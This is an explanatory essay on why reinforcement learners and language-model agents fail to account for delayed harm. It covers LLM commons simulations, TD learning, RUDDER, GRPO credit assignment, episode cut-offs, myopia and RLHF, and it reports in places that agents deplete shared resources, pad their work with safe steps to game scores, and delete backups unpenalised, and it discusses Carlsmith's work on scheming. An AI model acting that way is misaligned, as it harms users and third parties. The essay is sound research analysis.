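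Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let the agents propose binding laws, written as short computer programs, and pass them by majority vote. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round, and any agent that ran short with no savings was permanently eliminated. When fish were plentiful, groups across eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, reached the end without anyone starving in 52.5% of runs without laws and 75.0% of runs with them. After correction for multiple comparisons, this difference could have been due to chance.

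When Rehm shrank the lake until it could no longer feed all five members of a group, laws hardly helped, raising the success rate only from zero to 2.5%. Letting the models reason at length raised it to 27.5%, and so did starting the group with a reserve of 100 units. All the successful groups that reasoned longer removed members, while nearly all the successful groups with a reserve kept all five.

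### Delay or conflict

Discounting explains little of what happened in GovSim. Each ton of fish left in the lake becomes two tons a month later, as long as the lake has room for them. An agent with the lake to itself would therefore benefit from emptying it only if it valued a ton of fish next month at less than half as much as a ton now.

Conflict gives an agent a much stronger reason to overfish. An agent that spares a ton gets back only 0.4 of a ton if all five agents split what it grows into. But calculated self-interest doesn't explain the worst failures well. In the repeat study, each copy of GPT-4o-mini took 20 tons in the first month, which emptied the lake. Restraint would have earned each copy 120 tons over the year. The warning fixed this completely without changing the payoffs. Piatti and colleagues conclude that most models failed because they could not work out the long-term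 effects of their choices. As evidence, they report that models choosing a catch without any group interaction picked a sustainable one at most 30% of the time.

Another explanation is that the warning worked by assuring each agent that the others would hold back. An agent that expects its rivals to take everything has little reason to leave any fish, and it may still expect this when it chooses without a group. Conflict does seem to matter for the stronger models. They often sustained the resource but did worse when they couldn't talk, and GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3% when a selfish newcomer joined an established group.

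*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two causes. In its simulation, four copies of a model run households that draw on a shared energy store, which refills along the same kind of curve as Clark's fish. The households can't communicate, but they can use less power. The three models tested, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, all kept the store healthy when it could refill fast enough to meet demand. In the scarcest of the main conditions, the models drained it almost completely within 24 rounds in 29 of 30 runs, and more than 90% of the resulting shortfall came in the second half of the run.

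The researchers then calculated what ideal decision-makers would do in that condition, using two discount factors per round:

| Who decides | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| One planner for all four households | Store survives | Store survives |
| Each household for itself | Store survives | Store runs down |

At these discount factors, the store runs down only when self-interest and heavier discounting combine. The language models' results resembled that case. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not conclude that the models discount at 0.90, since poor planning, a misunderstanding of how the store refills or a failure to coordinate would produce the same pattern. More reasoning greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini but not for the other two, so the cause may differ between models. Putting a single copy of each model in charge of all four households would help identify the cause,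 because conflict could not explain any depletion that remained.

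## A simulated learner whose penalty comes many steps later

In the fishery and energy simulations, impatience, rivalry and poor planning could all produce the same collapse. A much simpler simulation removes impatience by not discounting future rewards (γ = 1) and removes rivalry by having only one learner. The penalty always arrives before the episode ends. If the learner still behaves as though the penalty were small, the problem is in credit assignment.

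The example is again an action that gives a reward of +1 immediately and a penalty of −10 later. After acting, the learner passes through the same series of situations every time, with no further choices, until the penalty arrives. Let k be the step on which it arrives, counting the action as step 1, so an immediate penalty would have k = 1.

### Learning one step at a time

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, is a common way to learn value estimates. After each step, the learner takes the reward it has just received, adds its estimate for the next situation, and moves its estimate for the previous situation part of the way towards that sum:

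new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + next estimate − old estimate)

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way each time.

The learner can update its estimates before the episode ends, but a late penalty takes many episodes to affect the estimate for the action that caused it. In the first episode, the −10 changes only the estimate for the step on which it arrives. In the second, the estimate one step earlier begins to move towards that changed value, and so on back to the action. With k = 10 and α = 0.1, the penalty doesn't affect the action's estimate until the tenth episode, and then only by one ten-billionth of its size (0.1¹⁰). Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove the same result for the first update in *RUDDER*.

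If all estimates start at zero, the learning goes like this:

| Episodes | Share of the +1 learned | Share of the −10 learned | Estimate for the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.1% | Almost none | +0.65 |
| 50 | 99.5% | 2.5% | +0.75 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 10.3% | −0.03 |
| 100 | 100.0% | 54.9% | −4.49 |
| 200 | 100.0% | 99.6% | −8.96 |

Suppose refusing the action is worth 0 and the learner always picks the option with the higher estimate. Once the learner has tried the action, it will keep taking it until the 64th episode, losing 576 points in all.

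### Where the numbers come from

Let f(j, n) be the share of the penalty included in the estimate for step j after n episodes, where j = 1 is the step on which the penalty arrives, j = 2 is the step before it, and j = k is the step on which the action is taken. We use j = 0 for the penalty itself, so f(0, n) is always 1. Every other share starts at 0.

The learner updates the situations in the order it meets them. When it updates one estimate, the next one along therefore still has its value from the previous episode, which gives

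f(j, n) = (1 − α) × f(j, n − 1) + α × f(j − 1, n − 1)

Now imagine tossing a coin n times, with a chance α of heads on each toss. What is the chance of at least j heads? If the last toss is tails, which has probability 1 − α, the first n − 1 tosses must already include j heads. If it is heads, they need only j − 1. The chance of at least j heads therefore follows the same rule as f(j, n), and it has the same starting values, because zero heads are certain and no tosses produce no heads. The two must be equal:

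share of the penalty learned = P(Binomial(n, α) ≥ k)

where Binomial(n, α) is the number of heads in n tosses. The immediate +1 needs only one head, and the chance of at least one in 50 tosses is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. The penalty needs ten heads, and 50 tosses produce only five on average.

The learner has absorbed about half of the penalty after k/α episodes, when the average number of heads reaches k. At α = 0.1, absorbing half of a penalty on the hundredth step would take about 1,000 episodes. A higher learning rate speeds this up, but each new outcome then overwrites more of the earlier ones, so the estimate fluctuates more if outcomes vary. Updating the situations in reverse order at the end of each episode saves only k − 1 episodes, which raises the share learned after 50 episodes from 2.5% to 6.7%.

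All of this assumes the learner follows the same path every time. If chance or exploration sends it along different paths, the penalty has to spread back through many more estimates. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that the number of updates needed then grows exponentially with the delay. On the fixed path, the first update is just as tiny but the number of episodes needed grows only in proportion to k, so a tiny first update doesn't by itself establish exponential growth.

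### Waiting for the full return

The learner could instead wait until the episode ends and then move its estimate towards the total it received. Researchers call this Monte Carlo learning. In the example the total is −9, so a single episode moves the estimate for the action from 0 to −0.9, however large k is.

But the total also includes the rewards from all the other steps. Suppose there are 400 of them, and the reward on each varies independently with a standard deviation of 2. Their sum then has a standard deviation of 40, more than four times the loss of 9. Averaging over n episodes divides this noise by the square root of n, so it takes about 80 episodes to reduce it to half the size of the loss and 1,600 to reduce it to 1.

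A learner with a fixed learning rate never averages the noise away, because it keeps giving weight to its latest episodes. In this example, the estimate would keep varying with a standard deviation of about 9.2 at α = 0.1, according to a formula that Arjona-Medina and colleagues derive. If the noise follows a bell curve, the learner would rate the harmful action above zero about one time in six, however long it trained. TD learning avoids most of this noise because it replaces the rest of the episode with a single estimate that doesn't depend on how the episode turns out, but that estimate may be wrong for a long time.

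Many current methods skip value estimates for actions and adjust the probability of each action directly, in proportion to the return that followed. They have the same difficulty. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value*, calculate how clearly such an adjustment stands out from the noise when there is no discounting:

signal-to-noise ratio ≈ (average adjustment)² ÷ (V × C + W)

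Here V is the variance of the rewards that arrive between the action and its consequence, W is the variance that would remain without them, and C does not depend on the rewards. When V is large, doubling it halves the ratio. Doubling the number of episodes used for each adjustment doubles the ratio, so more training time and computing power can make up for the noise.

Lowering γ takes less computation, and Hung and colleagues describe it as one of the most common ways to stabilize learning. But it shrinks the late penalty along with the noise.

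### Eligibility traces

Eligibility traces are a compromise between the two methods. The learner keeps a number, called a trace, for each situation it has recently visited. The trace starts at 1, and the learner multiplies it by γ × λ on every step. When a reward differs from what it expected, the learner corrects all the recent estimates, each in proportion to its trace. Setting λ to 0 gives one-step TD learning, and setting it to 1 gives, in effect, the full return.

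With λ = 0.9 and k = 10, the action's trace has shrunk to 0.39 by the time the penalty arrives. The first episode therefore changes the action's estimated value by +0.10 for the immediate reward and −0.39 for the penalty, which brings the estimate below zero. One-step TD learning took 64 episodes to produce a negative estimate.

For a penalty on the hundredth step, the trace is only about 0.00003. Raising λ to 0.99 increases it to 0.37, but the learner's updates then also include the noise from a hundred steps. Traces extend the reach of TD learning without changing the trade-off, because they assign credit by recency. A step just before the penalty always gets more blame than a much earlier one, whichever caused the penalty.

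### Two methods from 2019

RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2019, instead moves the late reward to earlier steps. A neural network with a memory reads recordings of complete episodes and learns, at every step, to predict the episode's total reward. When the prediction changes, RUDDER gives the change as a reward to the step that caused it.

Suppose the learner takes the example action in half of its episodes. Before it chooses, the network should predict a total of −4.5. If it acts, the prediction falls to −9, so the action immediately receives −4.5. If it refuses, the prediction rises to 0, so the refusal receives +4.5. Later steps receive nothing because they don't change the prediction. The learner then only has to average the immediate rewards. The rewards in each episode still add up to the original total, with a correction at the end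 for any prediction error, so the best behaviour stays the same.

The researchers tried this on small artificial tasks. In one, an agent had to walk to a time bomb to defuse it. Each step towards the bomb brought a small immediate penalty, each step away brought a small immediate reward, and an agent that had reached the bomb had a 50% chance of receiving 1,000 points at the end. In another, the right first two moves lost the agent 50 points immediately and gained it 150 on the twentieth step, while any other first two moves gained it 50. RUDDER learned every task significantly faster than methods using full returns or eligibility traces wherever the researchers compared them, and its lead grew with the delay.

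The results on Atari video games were more mixed. Across 52 games, adding RUDDER to a standard method called PPO made learning faster in 32 and raised the final score in 29, not far from the 26 expected by chance. The gains were larger in four games chosen for their long delays, including *Bowling*. The researchers acknowledge that the network performs poorly on very long sequences and that its mistakes can produce false rewards.

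In Temporal Value Transport, a method from Hung and colleagues at DeepMind, the agent stores a record of each moment and searches those records when predicting future reward. If it retrieves an old moment strongly enough, the method adds the agent's current value prediction to that moment's reward. The calculation therefore leaves out the period in between and its noise. In mice, sickness similarly reactivated the neurons that had responded to a flavour half an hour before.

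In the main tests, the agent moved through three rooms. In one task, it could pick up a key in the first room, collected apples for points in the second, and needed the key to open a door to a reward in the third. The agent with value transport learned to fetch the key, but the comparison agents did not do so reliably. When the points from the apples varied little, however, even a simpler agent with γ = 1 learned to fetch it. The delay was the same, so the variation in points must have been the main obstacle.

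One of Hung and colleagues' tasks involved only losses. A red key in the first room led to a loss of 1 in the third, a blue key to a loss of 10, and no key to a loss of 20. They report that the method worked here too. This task is closer to the present problem than the others, but the first room offered no immediate reward for choosing badly.

Value transport could also credit the wrong moments, and it slightly hurt performance on one task that needed no long-term credit. It never activated in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player must complete a long sequence of moves before scoring anything.

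*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later methods that simplify the idea behind RUDDER. One drops the step-by-step predictions and directly fits a reward for each step, so that the rewards add up to the episode's total. Another fits the total using only a random selection of steps, which takes less computation. The simplest divides the total equally among all the steps, without identifying the cause, but a similar method is now standard in training language models.

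### One score for a hundred thousand tokens

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To train it by reinforcement, developers often let it finish a whole task and then give it a single score, such as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on how to divide that score among the model's actions.

GRPO, a widely used method, gives every token in an attempt the same credit. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's credit is its score minus the group's average. If three of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.375, so every token in a successful attempt counts as 0.625 better than average, and every token in a failed one as 0.375 worse.

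Unlike TD learning, this method has no discounting, and it has no lag because the score reaches the first token as directly as the last. But a fatal mistake on the third turn gets the same blame as each of the dozens of sensible actions after it. As with any full return, the model can learn which action was at fault only by comparing many attempts.

Suppose a certain command on turn 3 lowers the chance of success from 60% to 40%, and half of all attempts include it. Attempts with the command average 0.1 below the overall mean, but each one scores either 0.5 above it or 0.5 below it. The model needs about 100 attempts with the command before this shortfall is two standard errors from zero.

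That may be acceptable for a short answer. Zhang puts answers to school mathematics problems at 200 to 800 tokens, and answers to competition problems at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. Agents that use tools run much longer. In one setup for repairing software, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, and an agent operating a computer may use up to a million tokens. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse over 100 turns than over one, but says elsewhere that no multiplier based on length alone holds in general. The second claim is safer, since much depends on how the actions and outcomes vary together. Some agents trained this way end up repeating a few safe actions, a failure that one research team named the "echo trap".

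### Scoring the steps

Most of the newer methods give separate credit to each step of reasoning or each turn of an agent. Many of them descend from older ideas. Some predict the final score at intermediate points and use the change as credit, as RUDDER did. Others look back from the outcome and ask what would have happened if the model had done something else. These are some of the gains that Zhang lists:

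| Method | How it gives credit | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| SPRO | Removes a step and measures how far the chance of a correct answer falls | Training 3.4 times as efficient as GRPO |
| AgentPRM | Learns a value estimate for each turn by TD learning | 8 times as sample-efficient as labelling steps by running continuations |
| TARL | A language model judges each turn | Pass rate over 6% higher on a test of tool use |
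| Turn-PPO | Treats each turn as a single action | Better final scores than PPO in a shopping task and a puzzle game |

Only some of these figures show what an agent gains from credit for each step. SPRO improved on GRPO, but on reasoning problems answered in a single response, where the runs are short. AgentPRM's figure compares two ways of scoring steps. TARL's researchers also added mathematics problems to the training, which may account for part of their result. Each team chose its own baseline, and Zhang declines to rank the methods.

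A judge that scores each turn as it happens can also miss the harm. Deleting a file on turn 5 may look like useful tidying, even if the agent needs the file on turn 60. SWEET-RL therefore trains its judge with information the agent doesn't have, including the correct answer and the rest of the run. HCAPO uses a language model to generate alternatives to each turn after the run has finished. Neither method can account for harm that occurs after the final score.

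If a method adds up the step scores, a string of good steps can outweigh one disastrous step, and a model can learn to pad its work with safe steps. A method called PURE instead values each point in the reasoning by the worst step still to come, so later good steps cannot cancel a bad one.

Looking back can also give the wrong answer. Suppose an agent restarts a server whenever a certain fault is present, the log doesn't record the fault, and every run succeeds. Restarting may have rescued the runs with the fault. It's also possible that those runs would have succeeded without a restart, and that a restart would have ruined the healthy ones. The log is identical in both cases, so it can't show whether restarting helps or harms on average. Zhang proves this in general terms and says the reliable test is to restore the exact situation before the action and try both options. Researchers can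 do that in many simulations, but they can't return a live website or a human user to an earlier state.

### Are late penalties harder to learn than late rewards?

The sign of the late outcome makes no difference in the binomial formula, so a learner that always follows the same path learns about a late +10 exactly as slowly as a late −10. The sign matters when the learner can choose its path, because its choices determine what evidence it gets.

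If the signs in the example are reversed, the action gives −1 at once and +10 on the tenth step. A one-step TD learner that tries this action once lowers its estimate to −0.1. If it always picks the option with the higher estimate, it never tries the action again, and the later +10 never reaches its estimate. The learner with the late penalty keeps taking its action because of the immediate +1, and so gets the experience that corrects its estimate. In this respect, the late reward is harder to learn than the late penalty. Exploring, which means sometimes choosing at random, solves this problem. If the learner tries the action in one episode out of ten, it needs about 640 episodes to make the 64 tries that turn the estimate positive.

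A learner that has begun to avoid a harmful action can still return to it. When the learner in the main example stops after 64 tries, it estimates the action's value at −0.03, although the true value is −9. That estimate is low enough for it to prefer an alternative worth 0. But if the alternative later falls to −1, the learner will go back to the harmful action and take it about ten more times before giving it up again.

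Avoidance also keeps a learner from correcting some mistakes. If noise makes a good action look harmful, the learner stops taking it and doesn't discover the error, as it would if noise had made the action look too good and it had kept taking it. The rats most sensitive to shock had a similar problem the day after a test session, when they kept avoiding a lever that could no longer hurt them.

If a penalty fades while no harm is occurring, the learner may return to the old behaviour. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (Hiremath, 2026) reports this kind of relapse in simulated networks of up to 1,000 nodes, but it is a small study by a single author.

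Late harm is even harder to learn about when it is rare. Suppose the −10 is an average, and the action causes a loss of 1,000 once in every hundred times. A learner that takes the action 50 times has a 61% chance of seeing no loss, and then even perfect credit assignment would leave it with an estimate of +1. If the loss is 10,000 and occurs once in a thousand times, that chance rises to 95%. Rare late rewards pose the same statistical problem, but developers can let an agent win any number of times during training, whereas even one of the losses may be too harmful to allow.

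GRPO is particularly weak here because it learns only from differences in score within a group of attempts. If a harm spoils one attempt in a hundred and every other attempt succeeds, a group of eight will include a spoiled attempt less than 8% of the time. In the other groups, all eight scores are equal, so the model learns nothing.

One partial remedy is to reuse the few examples that exist. RUDDER stores episodes whose outcome its network predicted badly and trains the network on them more often than on others. A single surprising loss can then influence many updates, though the network still has only one example from which to learn the cause.

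## An agent whose episode ends before the harm arrives

A learner that meets its penalty before the episode ends can eventually correct its estimate, however slowly. The button game from *Open Problems with Myopia* removes that possibility, because pressing the button gives +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. A learner that presses every time scores −9 in each episode after the first, while one that never presses scores 0. Within a single episode, though, pressing always pays:

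| In the previous episode | Score for pressing now | Score for not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| The learner pressed | −9 | −10 |
| The learner did not press | +1 | 0 |

If training scores each episode separately, pressing earns the learner 1 regardless of what it did in earlier episodes, so it learns to press every time. Raising the discount factor doesn't change this, because it only weights rewards within an episode. Better credit assignment doesn't help either, because the −10 in an episode comes from what the learner did in an earlier one.

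GRPO, which compares a language model's attempts with one another, removes the inherited loss completely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts after an earlier press and presses in four of them. The attempts with a press score −9 and the others score −10. The average is −9.5, so pressing counts as 0.5 better than average and not pressing as 0.5 worse. Without the earlier press, the scores would be 1 and 0 and the average would be 0.5, so the credit would be the same.

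An action can sometimes change the reward in a later episode, which one commenter on the essay found strange. This can't happen in a board game, but a system that recommends news serves many of the same readers the next day. What it recommends today can therefore affect its reward tomorrow, even if its developers start a new episode every morning.

### What the algorithm does at the cut-off

An episode can end because of something that happened in it or because time ran out. *Gymnasium* (2024), a paper on a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, calls the first termination and the second truncation. If a racing episode terminates after a fixed number of laps, the agent should drive as well as possible over exactly those laps. If the episode is only truncated there, the agent should drive as though the race will continue.

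The difference comes down to one term in the target towards which TD learning moves an estimate:

at a termination: target = reward

at a truncation: target = reward + γ × estimate for the last situation

A learner that treats a time limit as a termination counts all reward after the limit as zero. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2017) illustrates this with a game in which an agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump gives a reward of 1, and every later step in the trap gives −1. If training treats the time limit as a termination and the agent can see the time remaining, the agent learns to stay put until the last step and then jump.

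If the trap instead gives a reward of −1 per step forever and γ is 0.99, the value of being in it is −100. Including that estimate at the cut-off changes the target for jumping in on the last step from +1 to 1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98.

Pardo and colleagues found the same behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward. When no reward was counted after the time limit and the robot was told how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward at the end. This gained a little distance, but the robot would have fallen if the episode had continued. When they added an estimate of future reward at the cut-off, a robot trained on episodes of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

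Short training episodes can thus produce behaviour that works for much longer. But the robot could learn how bad falling is because it fell during training. Pardo and colleagues note that the method depends on reliable predictions, and they recommend varying the starting situations so that the learner encounters enough of them.

In the earlier example, the episode ends at step 100 and the loss of 10 is due at step 150. If every run starts from the same point, none reaches the loss. If the learner's estimate for the situation at step 100 starts at zero, this loss never changes it, and adding the estimate to the return makes no difference. If some runs instead started from situations saved at step 100, the learner would meet the loss 50 steps later. The estimate could then reflect the loss, and adding it to the return of a run that stops at step 100 would count the later harm. The saved situation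 would also need to contain some visible trace of the action, because otherwise the learner would give the same estimate whether or not it had acted.

Saving situations is easy in a simulator, but training on a harm that takes ten years to arrive would require starting situations in which most of that time had already passed.

### Learners that gave up present reward

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners would sacrifice reward now to improve the situation they faced next. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous choice:

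| Previous choice | Reward for defecting | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gives a reward of 0.5 immediately and −1 on the next step, so it is a milder form of pressing the button. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, which in effect made each step its own episode.

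REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that adjusts the probability of each action according to the reward that follows, almost never learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, judging each learner by its reward on the last step of the interval. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, even though the rewards were the same and γ was still 0.

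The outer loop selects whole learners, while REINFORCE adjusts single actions. A learner that tends to cooperate has probably cooperated on the step before the evaluation, so it starts the evaluation in a better situation and is more likely to survive. Krueger and colleagues also tried an outer loop that added up the rewards over several steps. It produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, which suggests that a longer evaluation period can produce cooperation by itself.

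A learner can also cooperate without an outer loop. Q-learning, which keeps a value estimate for each action, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs with γ set to 0. Its estimate for cooperating came largely from steps where it had also cooperated on the previous step, and its estimate for defecting came largely from steps where it had also defected on the previous one. The estimates therefore overstated the immediate value of cooperating.

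The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses these results in his report *Scheming AIs* and wonders whether ordinary policy-gradient training might have a similar effect. A learner that cooperated yesterday scores better today, and the higher score might reinforce cooperating. But yesterday's choice adds the same amount to today's score whichever action the learner takes today. The bonus therefore reinforces cooperating when the learner happens to cooperate and defecting when it happens to defect. In plain REINFORCE, these effects cancel on average, leaving only the 0.5 that defecting gains today.

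Krueger and colleagues wanted their learners to stay short-sighted, so they counted cooperation as a failure. Their result also suggests that developers could address late harm by selecting learners on outcomes measured after the harm has arrived. A developer who chose between models by how their users were doing a year later would account for harms that appear within a year, but not harms that take ten. This selection is an outer loop around training, and Carlsmith thinks outer loops may exert much weaker pressure than the direct updates inside them.

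An outer loop can also encourage later effects that nobody wants. For example, a recommender can improve its score by making its audience more predictable. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender whose choices changed both what readers liked and which readers returned. Population-based training made its predictions more accurate, but it also made the audience change faster.

### Harm that is slower than the updates

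Lengthening the episode helps only up to a limit. Carlsmith points out that if training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no update can respond to a consequence that comes more than six months after the action. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Implicit extortion* that the limit is often much shorter.

He imagines a manipulator who asks an AI agent for $100 every day and launches a cyberattack whenever the agent refuses. If an attack costs the agent $150, the agent learns to pay. Suppose it still refuses one request in ten as exploration. Over ten requests, the manipulator collects $900 and carries out one attack, which costs him $500, for a profit of $400.

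Each payment saves the agent $50 compared with refusing. The harm comes later, when other people learn that the agent gives in and some of them start making demands too. Christiano argues that an ordinary reinforcement learner cannot learn to avoid this, because the bad reputation takes longer to form than the agent takes to change its policy.

If the agent updates its policy every week and its reputation for paying takes a year to attract new extortionists, about 50 updates will have reinforced paying before the first new extortionist appears. By then the agent pays almost every time. As in the button game, the loss results from earlier behaviour, so the agent faces the new demands whether it pays or refuses this week. Comparing this week's choices therefore still favours paying.

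Christiano notes that a model-based learner, which learns to predict consequences from its own experience, would still pay, because it would discover that refusing leads to an attack.

Trial and error could still work, but more slowly. A developer could run some copies of the agent that always pay and others that never do, leave them unchanged for a year and compare the results, much as Doll and Hill compared smokers with non-smokers. That would give one lesson a year, and the copies could learn nothing else in the meantime. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for agents that keep updating while they work, and it doesn't rule out learning about the harm from experience.

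### How developers train language-model agents

Published methods for training language-model agents often don't discount future rewards. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reproduce the results of research papers by writing and running code. Their formula compares scores within a group, as GRPO does, and has no discount factor.

Agent episodes are usually longer than a chat, but many harms take longer still to appear. Zhang puts typical agent runs at 10 to more than 100 turns. KLong averaged about 733 turns after supervised training, before reinforcement learning began. Reproducing a paper in full can take more than 12 hours, which Liu and colleagues considered too long for training, so they cut off each run at a time limit, such as two hours. They raised this limit in stages during reinforcement learning, which added 6.67 points to the model's average score on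 PaperBench, a test of reproducing research.

At the time limit, another language model scores the code against a detailed list of criteria. The formula adds no estimate of the value of what would have happened next, so it treats the cut-off as final even though the run only ran out of time. The run also takes place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that the system destroys after use, so later harm cannot occur during training. Code written for a customer stays in use and can cause harm later.

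Coding agents can also reach the limit on how much text a model can read at once. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model trained on tasks that imitate sessions in the editor Cursor. The model summarises its own work so that it can continue past this limit, often several times on hard tasks. *AutoCompact* (2026) trains an agent to choose when to write such a summary and rewards it for the final success of the task. Summaries let an episode run longer, but the reward still doesn't cover anything that happens after the task is finished.

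*Composer 2 Technical Report* also mentions a proposal by other researchers to exclude runs that exceed the length limit from the training updates. A harm that appeared only in those runs would then not influence the model.

Some developers are moving the cut-off earlier to save computing time. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) predict a coding agent's final reward from the first part of its run, using criteria drawn from experience with related tasks. Training on these predictions gave results 1.9 percentage points better than a method that completed every run, and used 52.7% fewer tokens. The prediction serves a similar purpose to Pardo and colleagues' value estimate, but it estimates the final score, so even an accurate prediction leaves out any harm that the score leaves out.

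In this kind of training, the episode boundary and the grader exclude late harm. The formula has no discounting, so there is no discount factor to raise. Six months is more than 2,000 times as long as a two-hour cut-off, so a fault that takes that long to appear comes well after the episode has ended. This evidence comes mostly from research papers, along with one company's report, and other developers may train their agents differently.

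Even when an episode is long enough for a harm to arrive, the grader may not check for it. Suppose an agent deletes a backup ten minutes into a two-hour run, and the grader only checks whether the program works. Extending the run to 12 hours would not lead to a penalty for the deletion unless the program needed the backup. A grader that checked for missing backups would penalise the deletion before anyone lost data.

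Carlsmith gives a similar example, in which a company rewards a model today for actions that seem likely to increase profit in the long run. The reward in a short episode can reflect late consequences in this way, but only those that a human or automated grader predicts.

### What a pretrained model already knows

The learners in the button game and the prisoner's dilemma learn only from their rewards. A language model is first trained to predict enormous amounts of human writing, including a great deal about delayed harms such as lung cancer and collapsed fisheries, so it learns that smoking kills without experiencing the harm itself. When a commenter asked Christiano which agents could handle long-term consequences if reinforcement learners could not, his answer included humans and AIs trained to imitate humans.

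*Open Problems with Myopia* argues that training a model on short episodes may make it care only about the short term, but does not guarantee this. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that developers reward for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. It might learn to want as many coins as possible in ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time, and both goals could earn the same reward. He compares this with evolution, which has never selected for effects a trillion years away, yet has produced some people who try to influence what happens then.

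A long horizon is not enough, however, to make a model give weight to late harm. A model that wanted gold coins forever would plan far ahead but might still ignore a river that its mine poisoned. It would also need to keep the concern for its victims that it could have picked up from human writing.

Whether training weakens that concern depends largely on how much acting on it lowers the model's score. If two ways of finishing a task get the same score and only one does harm later, the score creates no pressure to change the model's preference, though other updates might still change it by accident. In the button game, refusing to press loses the model 1 point per episode, so training discourages refusal.

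The size of that push depends on how often the model presses. Let p be its chance of pressing and α the learning rate. With plain REINFORCE, the log-odds of pressing rise by an average of α × p × (1 − p) per episode. With α at 0.1, a model that follows this average takes the following time to start pressing in half of its episodes:

| Initial chance of pressing | Episodes until it presses half the time |
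|---|---|
| 10% | About 130 |
| 1% | About 1,080 |
| 0.1% | About 10,100 |

A strong initial reluctance therefore protects the model for a long time, because training can't reinforce an action that the model hardly ever takes. But if the model presses at all, the reluctance only delays the result. Some methods also penalise a model for drifting from an earlier version of itself. Liu and colleagues use such a penalty, but they compare the model with its version from the previous round, so the penalty slows the drift without limiting the total.

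By the end, the model may press every time and still be able to explain why pressing is a bad idea.

The simulated fisheries offer some support for the objection, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 kept the lake stocked in the repeat study without any training on the game. But an empty lake would have hurt the agents themselves. The models also hadn't been rewarded for overfishing, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would still have limited their catch after such training.

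Krueger and colleagues' experiments separate the training horizon from the horizon on which a learner acts, but a single number controlled each agent's choices in their prisoner's dilemma. Such an agent has no knowledge of the future that short episodes could preserve or erase. Researchers could test the objection by starting with one pretrained language model and describing the button's delayed loss to it in words. They would train some copies on scores that include the loss and others on scores that leave it out, then give all of them unrelated tasks in which they could avoid a late harm without giving anything up. If the copies trained without the loss did more late harm in those tasks, short episodes would have weakened their concern for the future in general. If both groups behaved alike, training without the loss would have taught the copies little more than to press that button.

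## Chat assistants trained on immediate approval

People usually judge a chat assistant's reply before they have acted on it, and developers use those judgements as rewards. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person picks the better of two replies to the same message. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second program that scores replies. In a common version, a one-point lead means people are expected to prefer that reply about 73% of the time. The assistant then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can supply a similar score. In either case, the episode typically ends with the reply, before any bad advice in it can do damage.

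This kind of judgement is foresight feedback, because the rater has to guess how things will turn out. In hindsight feedback, the rater has already seen the outcome.

### How Google measured a late loss from advertising

Google's search advertising had a similar problem years before chat assistants did. More ads on a page can bring in more clicks that day, but people who keep seeing poor ads gradually learn to ignore them, which is called ads blindness. According to internal Google slides released by the U.S. Department of Justice (2023), this effect takes weeks to become observable. Companies usually judge a change by an A/B test, in which one random group of users gets the new version and another keeps the old one. Most of these tests last two weeks or less.

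Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 5% immediately, but users gradually come to click 8% less often, with 63% of that decline in the first 60 days. On day 14, revenue would still be 3.3% above its old level. It would drop below that level after about 54 days and eventually settle 3.4% below it.

Running the test for longer doesn't solve the problem by itself. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that clicks also vary with the season and with other changes to the site, often by more than they do with users' learning. They therefore ran a test for months, typically about three, and then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference had to come from what the groups had experienced earlier. To track the loss as it happened, they also drew a fresh random group each day, showed it the new version for that day only,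 and compared it with the users who had been seeing the new version all along and had had time to learn from it.

These studies take so long that the team had only a few. It used them to build a model that, like a value estimate, predicts the late effect from things Google can measure early. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the main influence on this effect was the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, including the pages the ads led to.

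As a result, in 2011 Google changed the auction that ranks ads so that it counted an ad's long-term effect on users. The company also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for users and for the business.

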